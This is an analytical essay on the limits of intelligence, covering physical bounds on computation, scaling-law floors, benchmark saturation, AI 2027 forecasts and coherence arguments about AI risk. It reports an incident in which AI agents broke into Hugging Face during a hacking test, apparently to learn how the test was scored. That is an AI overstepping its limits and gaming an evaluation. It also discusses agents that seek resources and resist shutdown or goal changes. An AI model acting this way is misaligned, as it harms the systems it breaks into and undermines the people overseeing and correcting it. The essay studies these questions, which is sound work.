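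Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, so a table marking each as a win, draw or loss would need about 10⁴⁵ bits. A player can also claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and counting those moves would make the table at most about 100 times larger. At one bit per nucleus, the larger table would need 10²² kilograms of matter, about a seventh of the mass of the Moon. Filling it in would use a tiny share of the operations available, so Hutter is right about chess by an enormous margin.

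Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Even at one operation per position, working through them all would take about 10⁵⁰ times as many operations as the universe could have performed. A complete table is therefore impossible, but perfect play may not need one. Proving the result for checkers required searching only about 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which reduces the exponent by about a third. The same reduction would bring Go down to roughly 10¹¹⁵ positions, just within Lloyd's limit.

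This extrapolation is very crude, and rules against repeating a position make Go harder, because the value of a position then depends on earlier moves. There might also be a shortcut, as there is in Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles and a short formula gives perfect play for piles of any size. Nobody has found such a formula for Go or proved that none exists. Hutter's "likely not" is therefore certainly right for a complete table and a reasonable guess for any other method.

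### Energy and intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, uses Landauer's limit to calculate the minimum power needed for a given level of intelligence, defined as a weighted score on a fixed list of tasks. Perrier assumes that each irreversible operation adds at most α to the score. A system that works for τ seconds then needs at least k_BT ln 2/(ατ) watts per point, multiplied by an overhead factor for real hardware.

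Suppose a point requires 10²⁰ irreversible operations in one second. At room temperature, this takes at least 0.29 watts. Hardware that uses 35,000 times the minimum energy, as transistors do, needs about 10 kilowatts.

The weak point is the assumption that intelligence requires irreversible operations. Perrier argues that planning loses information by merging possible futures and overwriting memories. But Bennett's result covers every computation, so a planner could in principle keep the information or undo its intermediate steps. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises. The formula also can't give a figure for a real system until someone measures α.

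*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) studies how much a machine can save by knowing something about its tasks in advance. If a machine already contains b bits of information about a class of tasks, that information can reduce the number of irreversible operations needed by a factor of at most about 2ᵇ, ignoring a constant factor. Twenty bits could therefore reduce it by a factor of about a million. The proof uses a model based on Levin search, in which each extra bit of program doubles the work of finding it. By Landauer's limit, storing 20 bits may take as little as 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The minimum energy for storing knowledge is thus negligible compared with what the knowledge can save, though finding out which bits to store may take far more energy than storing them.

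### Why more computation may hardly improve a forecast

Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. If errors double every d days and a forecast is useful until its error reaches L, a forecast with initial error e stays useful for d · log₂(L/e) days. With a doubling time of two days, each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by only about 20 days, since a thousandfold is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

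The range of a forecast grows even more slowly with computation. Suppose a simulation divides the atmosphere into a grid, and its errors are proportional to the grid spacing. Making the grid a thousand times finer in all three dimensions, with time steps a thousand times shorter, takes 10¹² times as much computation. Replacing all the world's computers with one kilogram of matter running at 10⁴⁰ operations per second would provide 10¹⁹ times as much. The grid could then be about 56,000 times finer, which would halve the errors about 16 times and extend the forecast by about a month. This also assumes that someone has measured the atmosphere in equally fine detail.

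Real weather is harder to predict than this formula suggests, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. In 1969, Edward Lorenz argued that each improvement in detail might therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added 5 days, 2.5 days, 1.25 days and so on, no amount of detail would add more than 10 days in total.

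Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reported that forecasts for the middle latitudes were useful for about ten days. Their simulations suggested that making errors in the initial conditions ten times smaller would extend this by up to five days, but would improve thunderstorm forecasts much less.

Research with machine-learning models has reopened the question of whether weather can be predicted more than about two weeks ahead. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and obtained useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions helped a different model much less, which suggests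 that some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's errors. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another machine-learning model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, and such a model can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Two weeks remains a reasonable estimate of the limit, though nobody has proved it.

Chaos makes it hard to predict the exact state of a system, but not necessarily its averages. We can be confident that July in Paris will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. An agent that can keep measuring and correcting may not need long forecasts. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will be in a minute, but can keep it upright by reacting to each small movement.

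### Limits outside the computer

Genewein and colleagues' table of constraints on superintelligence covers limited observation and control, the physical bounds on computation, real time, physical manipulation, complexity theory and logic.

Real time matters when an experiment has no good substitute. Finding out directly whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years takes ten years, even if researchers run a thousand trials in parallel. A simulation could shorten the wait if it were accurate enough, but Genewein and colleagues list organisms, economies and societies among the systems that may be too complex to simulate precisely enough. A smarter researcher might still save time by choosing better experiments or finding an early sign of the eventual result.

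Rearranging matter takes time, energy and materials. Some arrangements are logically possible but can't exist in a finite space or with finite energy. Others can exist but take a long time to build. A mind that designs a better factory in a second still has to wait for it to be built.

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, the time needed to find perfect play in chess or Go, extended to boards of any size, grows exponentially in the worst case. This result doesn't establish how hard the games are on standard boards, and many practical problems are far easier than the worst case. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities, but in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Genewein and colleagues add that approximate solutions often work well with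 much less computation.

Logic sets limits that no amount of computing power removes, including Gödel's theorem and the lack of a general test for whether a program halts. Particular cases can still be easy, such as a program that prints one word and stops. A statement that one system can't prove may also have a proof in a stronger one.

Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, restore the pre-industrial climate or simulate a whole human brain. For example, the supercomputer El Capitan already has more than 100 times the computing power of the brain, by the estimates Hutter cites, yet nobody can simulate a human brain. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation would need, and simulating every molecule would take vastly more computing power than simulating every neuron.

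## Ceilings and infinities inferred from AI progress

People also infer limits from measurements of AI systems. A flattening curve suggests a ceiling, and a forecaster can extrapolate a steepening one to infinity on a particular date. Both conclusions depend heavily on what the test measures and which formula the forecaster fits to the results.

### The floor under a loss curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their losses with the formula

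L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches its floor, E.

The researchers estimated E at 1.69, using natural logarithms for the loss. A loss of 1.69 equals the uncertainty of guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. They estimated the other constants as A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about 100 times as much compute and halves the gap between the loss and E, from 0.25 to 0.12.

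In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered much of the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. Their floor was 1.82, only 0.16 below Chinchilla's loss. They also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow, since such precision would have required over 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. Both floors come from extending a curve beyond the data, so a modest change in the fit can remove a third of the apparent room for improvement.

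Even a reliable lower limit on prediction error wouldn't set an upper limit on capability. Text, like the tosses of a biased coin, is partly unpredictable even for an ideal predictor. The lower limit, E, includes this unavoidable uncertainty and any patterns that this kind of network can't learn.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, and those that require a difficult skill may be rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard maths problem. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that token, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Improving from 1% to 99% on these tokens lowers the average loss by less than 0.0005, or about 0.2% of Chinchilla's original distance to the floor.

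Predicting a text can even take more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in 2023 with lists of numbers and their prime factors. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to multiply, but a model that has read "8,633 =" must find the factors to predict what comes next. No known method lets ordinary computers factor numbers of many hundreds of digits in a practical time. A predictor very close to the floor might therefore have abilities that nobody who wrote its training text had.

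Thorstad instead notes that under these formulas loss falls only as a power of the inputs, far more slowly than the growth an intelligence explosion requires, and that a shortage of one input can hold back progress. By the 2022 formula, for example, a model with unlimited parameters but only 1.4 trillion training tokens would stay 0.16 above the floor. This is good evidence that loss will fall slowly, but much weaker evidence about abilities, because a tiny fall in loss can accompany a large gain in skill. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities.

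### A full score marks the end of the test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the news outlet QbitAI (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

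The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Errors can create a false ceiling, because a perfect mathematician would score 90% if five of 50 answers in the key were wrong.

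Test scores have a ceiling of 100% because a test has a limited number of problems. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem rise tenfold every year. If it starts at 5%, it will score 34%, 84%, 98% and 99.8% over the next four years. The yearly gain falls from a peak of 50 points to less than two, although the odds keep growing at the same rate. Once two models solve every problem, the test can't show which is better or by how much.

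METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This measure has no maximum, but the test runs out of long enough tasks. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes 90% of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the data. It might be 30 hours or 300, and the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

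It is also hard to tell from the early part of an S-shaped curve where it will level off. Suppose two quantities start at 0.01 and grow at the same initial rate, one towards a ceiling of 1 and the other towards 10. By the time unlimited exponential growth would have produced three doublings, they have reached 0.075 and 0.079, a difference that noisy data would hide. By the time it would have produced ten, they have reached 0.9 and 5.

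AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario and forecast of rapid AI progress, based one of its methods on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering on which the forecasters put the best human performance at 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal repeated the fit without fixing the ceiling and found that AI models had already almost reached their maximum. titotal doesn't believe this result but uses it to show how weakly the data constrain the ceiling. The forecasters had tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found that the choice hardly mattered. But all of these are above the best human performance, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the models would never match it.

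### Whether people are already close to the best possible

In 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence has an upper limit, and that people are wrong to treat it as unbounded, like height. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell explains that the ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the optimum. Machines may be faster and have better memories, but Chollet considers speed and memory separate from intelligence and thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

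A limit on a ratio doesn't limit the total output. An engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into work can become at most two and a half times as efficient, but a larger engine can burn a thousand times as much fuel. Similarly, if people need ten examples to learn something that an ideal learner could learn from eight, a machine can save only two examples, but it could still study a million subjects at once. So even if Chollet's claim is right about the ratio, it allows for machines far more capable than people.

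The evidence for that claim is limited. Towell cites ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples, and says that people score about 85% on it and AI systems much less. That comparison is out of date for the first version of ARC. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on that version. This score doesn't show that the model learns more efficiently than people, because it doesn't account for the enormous amount of data used in training.

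Towell names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum, but it is incomputable, and with only a few examples per ARC puzzle, its answers would depend heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine. So nobody can say how close people come to this optimum on ARC.

Towell accepts that human learning is efficient but rejects the idea that it is close to the best in general. The first objection is that no algorithm is best at every possible problem (the "no free lunch" theorem), so human thinking would suit the problems our ancestors faced and do badly on others. The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Solomonoff's predictor does have the best average score when simpler sources are given more weight. Even so, calling a learner "close to optimal" means little without specifying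 the problems it is judged on.

Another objection is that people can hold only about seven things in working memory at once. Towell argues that a notebook doesn't help with patterns that involve hundreds of variables together. Suppose 500 coins are arranged at random, except that the number of heads is always even. Any seven of them, or even any 499, look completely random. Someone who thinks of counting all the heads can still find the pattern with pencil and paper, so the objection applies only to patterns that are hard to find step by step.

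Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which people had failed to do reliably for decades. AlphaFold is evidence that machines can do things an unaided person can't, but not that they need less data to learn, because it learned from a very large collection of known structures.

Hutter asks whether people are already close to the top of the bounded Legg-Hutter scale. If we were, machines with enormous computing power but similar access to information would be more intelligent than us, but we could still understand them. They would differ from us mainly in speed and knowledge, and we could follow their actions by recording them and playing them back slowly.

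One reason Hutter takes this possibility seriously is that behaviour people once considered irrational often turns out to make sense once we identify the right goal. But he also argues that dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and that he knows of no good reason why the progression should stop with us. The progression doesn't show how much room is left above people. Chess endgame tables, which give exact answers, have shown that even world champions fall well short of perfect play.

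### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles ten times in 40 months and becomes 1,024 times as large. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 40 months, because the times (4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The tenth doubling ends after 26 months, the twentieth after 35, and the fiftieth a few days before the end of month 40.

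If the starting value is H₀, the value after t months is

H = H₀/(1 − t/40)^6.58

The exponent comes from the 10% reduction. At t = 40 the formula divides by zero, and for later times it raises a negative number to a fractional power, which gives a complex number. For example, titotal calculated the 2030 value of a similar curve from AI 2027 and got -2542 - 11372i.

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The date at which the quantity becomes infinite depends heavily on how quickly the doubling times shrink.

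| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until infinity if the first takes 4 months |
|---|---|
| 90% | 40 |
| 92% | 50 |
| 95% | 80 |
| 99% | 400 |
| 100% | never |

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, the second 4/2 months, the third 4/3, and so on. The doubling time tends to zero, but the total time has no upper limit. A hundred doublings take about 21 months, and a million take about 58 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, points out that standard economic models of self-improving AI leave out this kind of growth. These models make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of the current level, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

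The analysis also distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time one AI system takes to produce an improved successor. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 40 generations fit in 40 months. Each makes a finite improvement, so capability after 40 months is finite, though it may be astronomically large. If every generation squares the previous capability, starting from 2, the values are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit before that date.

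Few people who use these curves expect anything to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before the date when the curve becomes infinite, and argues that a hyperbola could still describe a large part of the growth. The physical limits on speed and signalling make it certain that the model will fail at some point, though those limits could be many orders of magnitude above today's computers.

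### What an infinite time horizon means

AI 2027 included a forecast of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that the best model completed 80% of tasks that took people 15 minutes. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took the same time. In another, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. The forecasters gave this accelerating version a probability of about 40% to 45%.

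Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland disagreed about how long the horizon had to be for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half, and Lifland estimated ten years. If a horizon of 15 minutes doubled every 4.5 months, it would reach these thresholds after about 45 and 73 months, counting 2,000 working hours in a year. On the accelerating curve, it would reach them after about 29 and 37 months. The choice of threshold matters much less on a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, because the curve passes every threshold before that date. The forecasts were earlier still because they assumed that AI would also speed up its own development.

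titotal objected that the date of the infinity didn't depend on the starting horizon. If the models could handle only tasks of a nanosecond, the formula would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. titotal also considered the 10% figure arbitrary and noted that the forecasters had treated it as exact. With only 11 data points from METR, very different curves could fit about equally well. Of two that titotal fitted, each with three adjustable constants, one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

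titotal also questioned the idea of an infinite horizon. Taken literally, it describes a task that a person could complete only with infinite time. In the project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, from December 2025, Lifland explains it differently. A horizon compares an AI with people, so it becomes infinite once the AI completes at least 80% of the tasks people can do at every length, within set limits on time and computing power. This doesn't require infinite intelligence or the ability to solve every problem.

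Suppose a model completes 99% of one-minute tasks, and its success rate falls on longer tasks but never below 85%. Its 80% horizon is infinite, while its 90% horizon might be a week. Whether a model has an infinite horizon therefore depends on the required success rate.

Lifland supports the idea with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. They could make 100 attempts at a problem in the time a normal programmer takes to make one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can recognise a correct solution. Both assumptions may fail on many long projects, such as designing a system that has to work for years.

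Lifland argues from this that if an AI with an infinite horizon is possible at a finite level of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. He concedes that the horizon might grow exponentially until just before it becomes infinite, though he expects the faster growth to begin earlier.

He also argues that long tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. A model that can manage a thousand-year project may need little extra skill for a two-thousand-year one, while going from one minute to two may require new specialised knowledge. titotal expects the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Neither had a direct measurement, and Lifland describes his estimates as rough intuitions.

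The project answered the nanosecond objection by making the doubling time depend on the AI's ability instead of the calendar, so a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. Suppose the horizon had been 15 nanoseconds in 2025, almost 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. If each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the infinity would be more than 160 years away instead of under four. This makes the model more sensible, but finding the date now requires knowing both the horizon and its current doubling time accurately.

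titotal also found that, extended backwards, the model implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI. The cause was an error in the code. The forecasters had assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time of a superhuman coder. Halfway between, the code gave a factor of 3.06, but Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this error moved the median forecast back by about nine months. Together with other corrections, it moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

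The project nevertheless concluded that it should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%. Its next model shortened each doubling by a median of 8% instead of 10%, measured in effective compute. More data would help settle the dispute, but the curves diverge slowly. Going from 15 minutes to 16 hours takes six doublings, which is 24 months if each takes four months and about 19 months if the first takes four and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. METR's measurements become unreliable at about 16 hours.

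### Whether acceleration can last

Thorstad argues that fast growth now isn't enough evidence for an intelligence explosion, which requires acceleration to continue through many orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad is doubtful partly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on them. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, since it comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

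AI progress can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find, because better AI can also supply more researchers. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and the rate of progress is proportional to their number. Progress then accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. For example, if the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it takes 25% less time than the last one, but if it takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer.

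Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, use a model of this kind to argue that strong acceleration is plausible. They cite, among other evidence, a study of linear-programming software, which solves certain planning problems. The study's 90% interval for how strongly progress responds to research runs from 0.82 to 2.42. Values above 1 mean acceleration, so the interval includes both acceleration and slowdown. In the simple model above, this range corresponds to each doubling needing between about 1.3 and 2.3 times as much work as the last.

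A critic of their draft doubted that twice as many AI researchers would produce twice as much research, because copies of one system would share the same blind spots, while human researchers bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring more people eventually has to accept less talented ones. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on the number of copies, since a few might be almost as useful as different people but a million might mostly repeat one another's work.

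Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. Training runs, experiments and chip factories might all limit AI research in this way. This is a strong argument against infinitely many improvements by a fixed date, because a bottleneck keeps the generation time above zero. It is weaker against a large but finite acceleration, since a tenfold speedup would still produce ten years of progress in one year.

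World population shows that an accelerating trend can mislead. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to such scepticism partly by defending a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider easier to support and nearly as worrying. How worrying a temporary acceleration would be depends on where it stops. A time horizon that starts at 15-minute tasks would reach tasks of about six working weeks after ten doublings and about 130 working years after twenty.

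## The perfectly coherent agent in arguments about AI risk

A forecast of how capable AI will become doesn't tell us what it will do with that capability. One influential argument tries to predict this from the behaviour of an ideal agent whose preferences contain no inconsistencies. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in 2015. It has four steps:

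1. Developers and competition will make AI systems more and more capable, which will remove inconsistencies that others could exploit.
2. An agent with no exploitable inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility seeks resources and resists changes to its goals.
4. Sufficiently capable AI will therefore seek resources and resist changes to its goals.

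Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utility, as long as it chooses the options that maximize it.

An example from Bales (2023), *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, helps explain step 3. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on when or where. More computers would let it win more games, and it would win no more if someone switched it off or reprogrammed it to play Go. Many other open-ended goals would give an agent the same reasons to gather resources and protect itself. An agent that only wants to win one game by Friday has much less reason to do either.

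Steps 2 and 3 are about an agent with no exploitable inconsistencies. Step 1 describes a process that removes them gradually, so it may produce such an agent only in the limit, but every real system results from a finite amount of work. The word "sufficiently" in step 4 obscures this gap. To close it, someone would have to show how quickly inconsistencies disappear as capability grows, and whether an agent with a few left behaves much like an agent with none.

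### A money pump with three fruits

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each by enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and £1. After three swaps it has an apple again and 97p. After 100 swaps it has a banana and no money, although it had a banana and 99p after the first swap.

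No utilities fit these preferences. The banana's utility would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's, which would make the apple's utility higher than itself. An agent that ranks the carrot first, the banana second and the apple third pays 2p to get the carrot and then refuses to swap it for an apple. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, points out that an agent with any consistent ranking avoids paying to go in circles. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another.

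Avoiding circles isn't enough to make an agent a maximiser of expected utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
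- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other probability.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

To derive step 2 from this theorem, one needs a money pump against every agent that violates any of the four.

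### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that step 2 does not constrain how an agent will behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales shows that this is true even of the agent with the three fruits. We can suppose that it values a banana at the first swap more than an apple, a carrot at the second swap more than a banana, and an apple at the third swap more than a carrot. The same fruit at different swaps now counts as a different outcome, so the agent's preferences are no longer circular, and it gets what it wants each time it pays.

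We can do this for any agent by giving a utility of 1 to the actions it takes and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximiser of twitching. It has no use for resources, so step 3 doesn't follow from step 2.

Shah sees the theorem as a way of summarising choices. With 100 possible outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of 100 entries describes them all. Gambles between outcomes add infinitely many choices, and 100 utilities are enough to describe those too. The theorem doesn't restrict what these utilities are, and the danger depends on which outcomes get high ones.

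Defenders reply that training would eliminate such strange utility functions. Most training grades an agent on its results. An agent that swaps fruit in circles for the sake of swapping ends up with the same fruit and less money, so it gets a lower grade, and training changes it until it stops. The argument then requires both that training produces agents that care about future results and that an agent behaves more like a maximiser the more effective it is at achieving those results.

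This restatement took shape over several years. Yudkowsky's 2015 essay *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent* presented coherence as a product of optimisation. Katja Grace argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, though not that every agent must have goals. In November 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the idea to long tasks. He argued that an agent that has to reach a distant result must keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles, which is much the same as behaving as if it wants the result.

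Defenders have also cited an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The incident is good evidence that existing systems can pursue an unintended result through many steps, but much weaker evidence that one utility function describes all their behavior.

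The restated argument is stronger than the original, but it is no longer a theorem, because it rests on claims about training that could be false. Shah expects people to build goal-directed AI and only denies that the theorem shows this. Training for results doesn't always produce an agent that seeks resources. KataGo trained on the results of millions of games, and nobody has seen it try to acquire more computers. It has no model of anything beyond the board, so the argument applies better to systems that have to understand the world to do their work.

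### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), checked the theorems cited for step 2 and found that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Some other results show that certain agents accept bets that are sure to lose, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

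Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent can have a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither to the other. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

An agent with a gap can lose money through trades that its preferences allow but don't require. It can swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either, and end up a dollar poorer for nothing. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents this loss, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent would therefore keep the album after giving up the egg. This policy never forces it to act against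 its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades are coming.

The point also affects transitivity and independence. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for both in 2022, but as Thornley notes, they assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses opportunities. Suppose an agent values both paintings and books but has no rate of exchange between them, so it refuses any trade that would lose it either. It will soon get one of two equally likely offers: three books for one of its paintings, or three paintings for one of its books. If it would refuse both, it gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever comes, it gains one painting and one book on average. It then acts as if a painting were worth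 between a third of a book and three books, which narrows the gap.

This gives the agent a reason to narrow some of its gaps, but only where such offers are likely and it can commit itself in advance. How complete a real system's preferences become would then depend on its circumstances. This matters in practice because Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have certain gaps so that they don't resist being switched off.

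### Whether capable systems will avoid exploitation

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict what AI will do. He objects to step 2 for a different reason, which is that nobody has a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to remove any risk of a disaster, whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion. This isn't a sure loss, however foolish it may look, because the disaster might otherwise have happened.

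He also doubts step 1, since many successful organisations remain exploitable. Suppose a company has three directors, and Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, which is the same kind of circle as in the fruit example. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because the circles do little harm or because voting has other benefits.

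A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could also lie to the agent, threaten it or use a better knowledge of the stock market, and even perfectly consistent preferences would not protect it from these tactics. The effort an agent spends on becoming consistent could instead go into learning about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. An AI with circular preferences may not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers a carrot to an apple and its successor doesn't, the successor might pay to give up the carrot.

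Bales therefore replaces step 1 with the weaker claim that development will push AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim is more plausible and is about finite systems. But it leaves open how close the approximation will be, and step 3 still depends on the utility function being open-ended.

### Whether errors become more coherent

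More intelligent beings may even be less consistent. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory, perhaps because people have more complicated preferences. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory of this kind in 2023. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, tested a version of the theory on language models.

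The researchers asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The table shows the calculation for a question with four options, where A is correct. Each answer is coded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so a wrong answer differs from the correct one on two options and has a squared error of 2.

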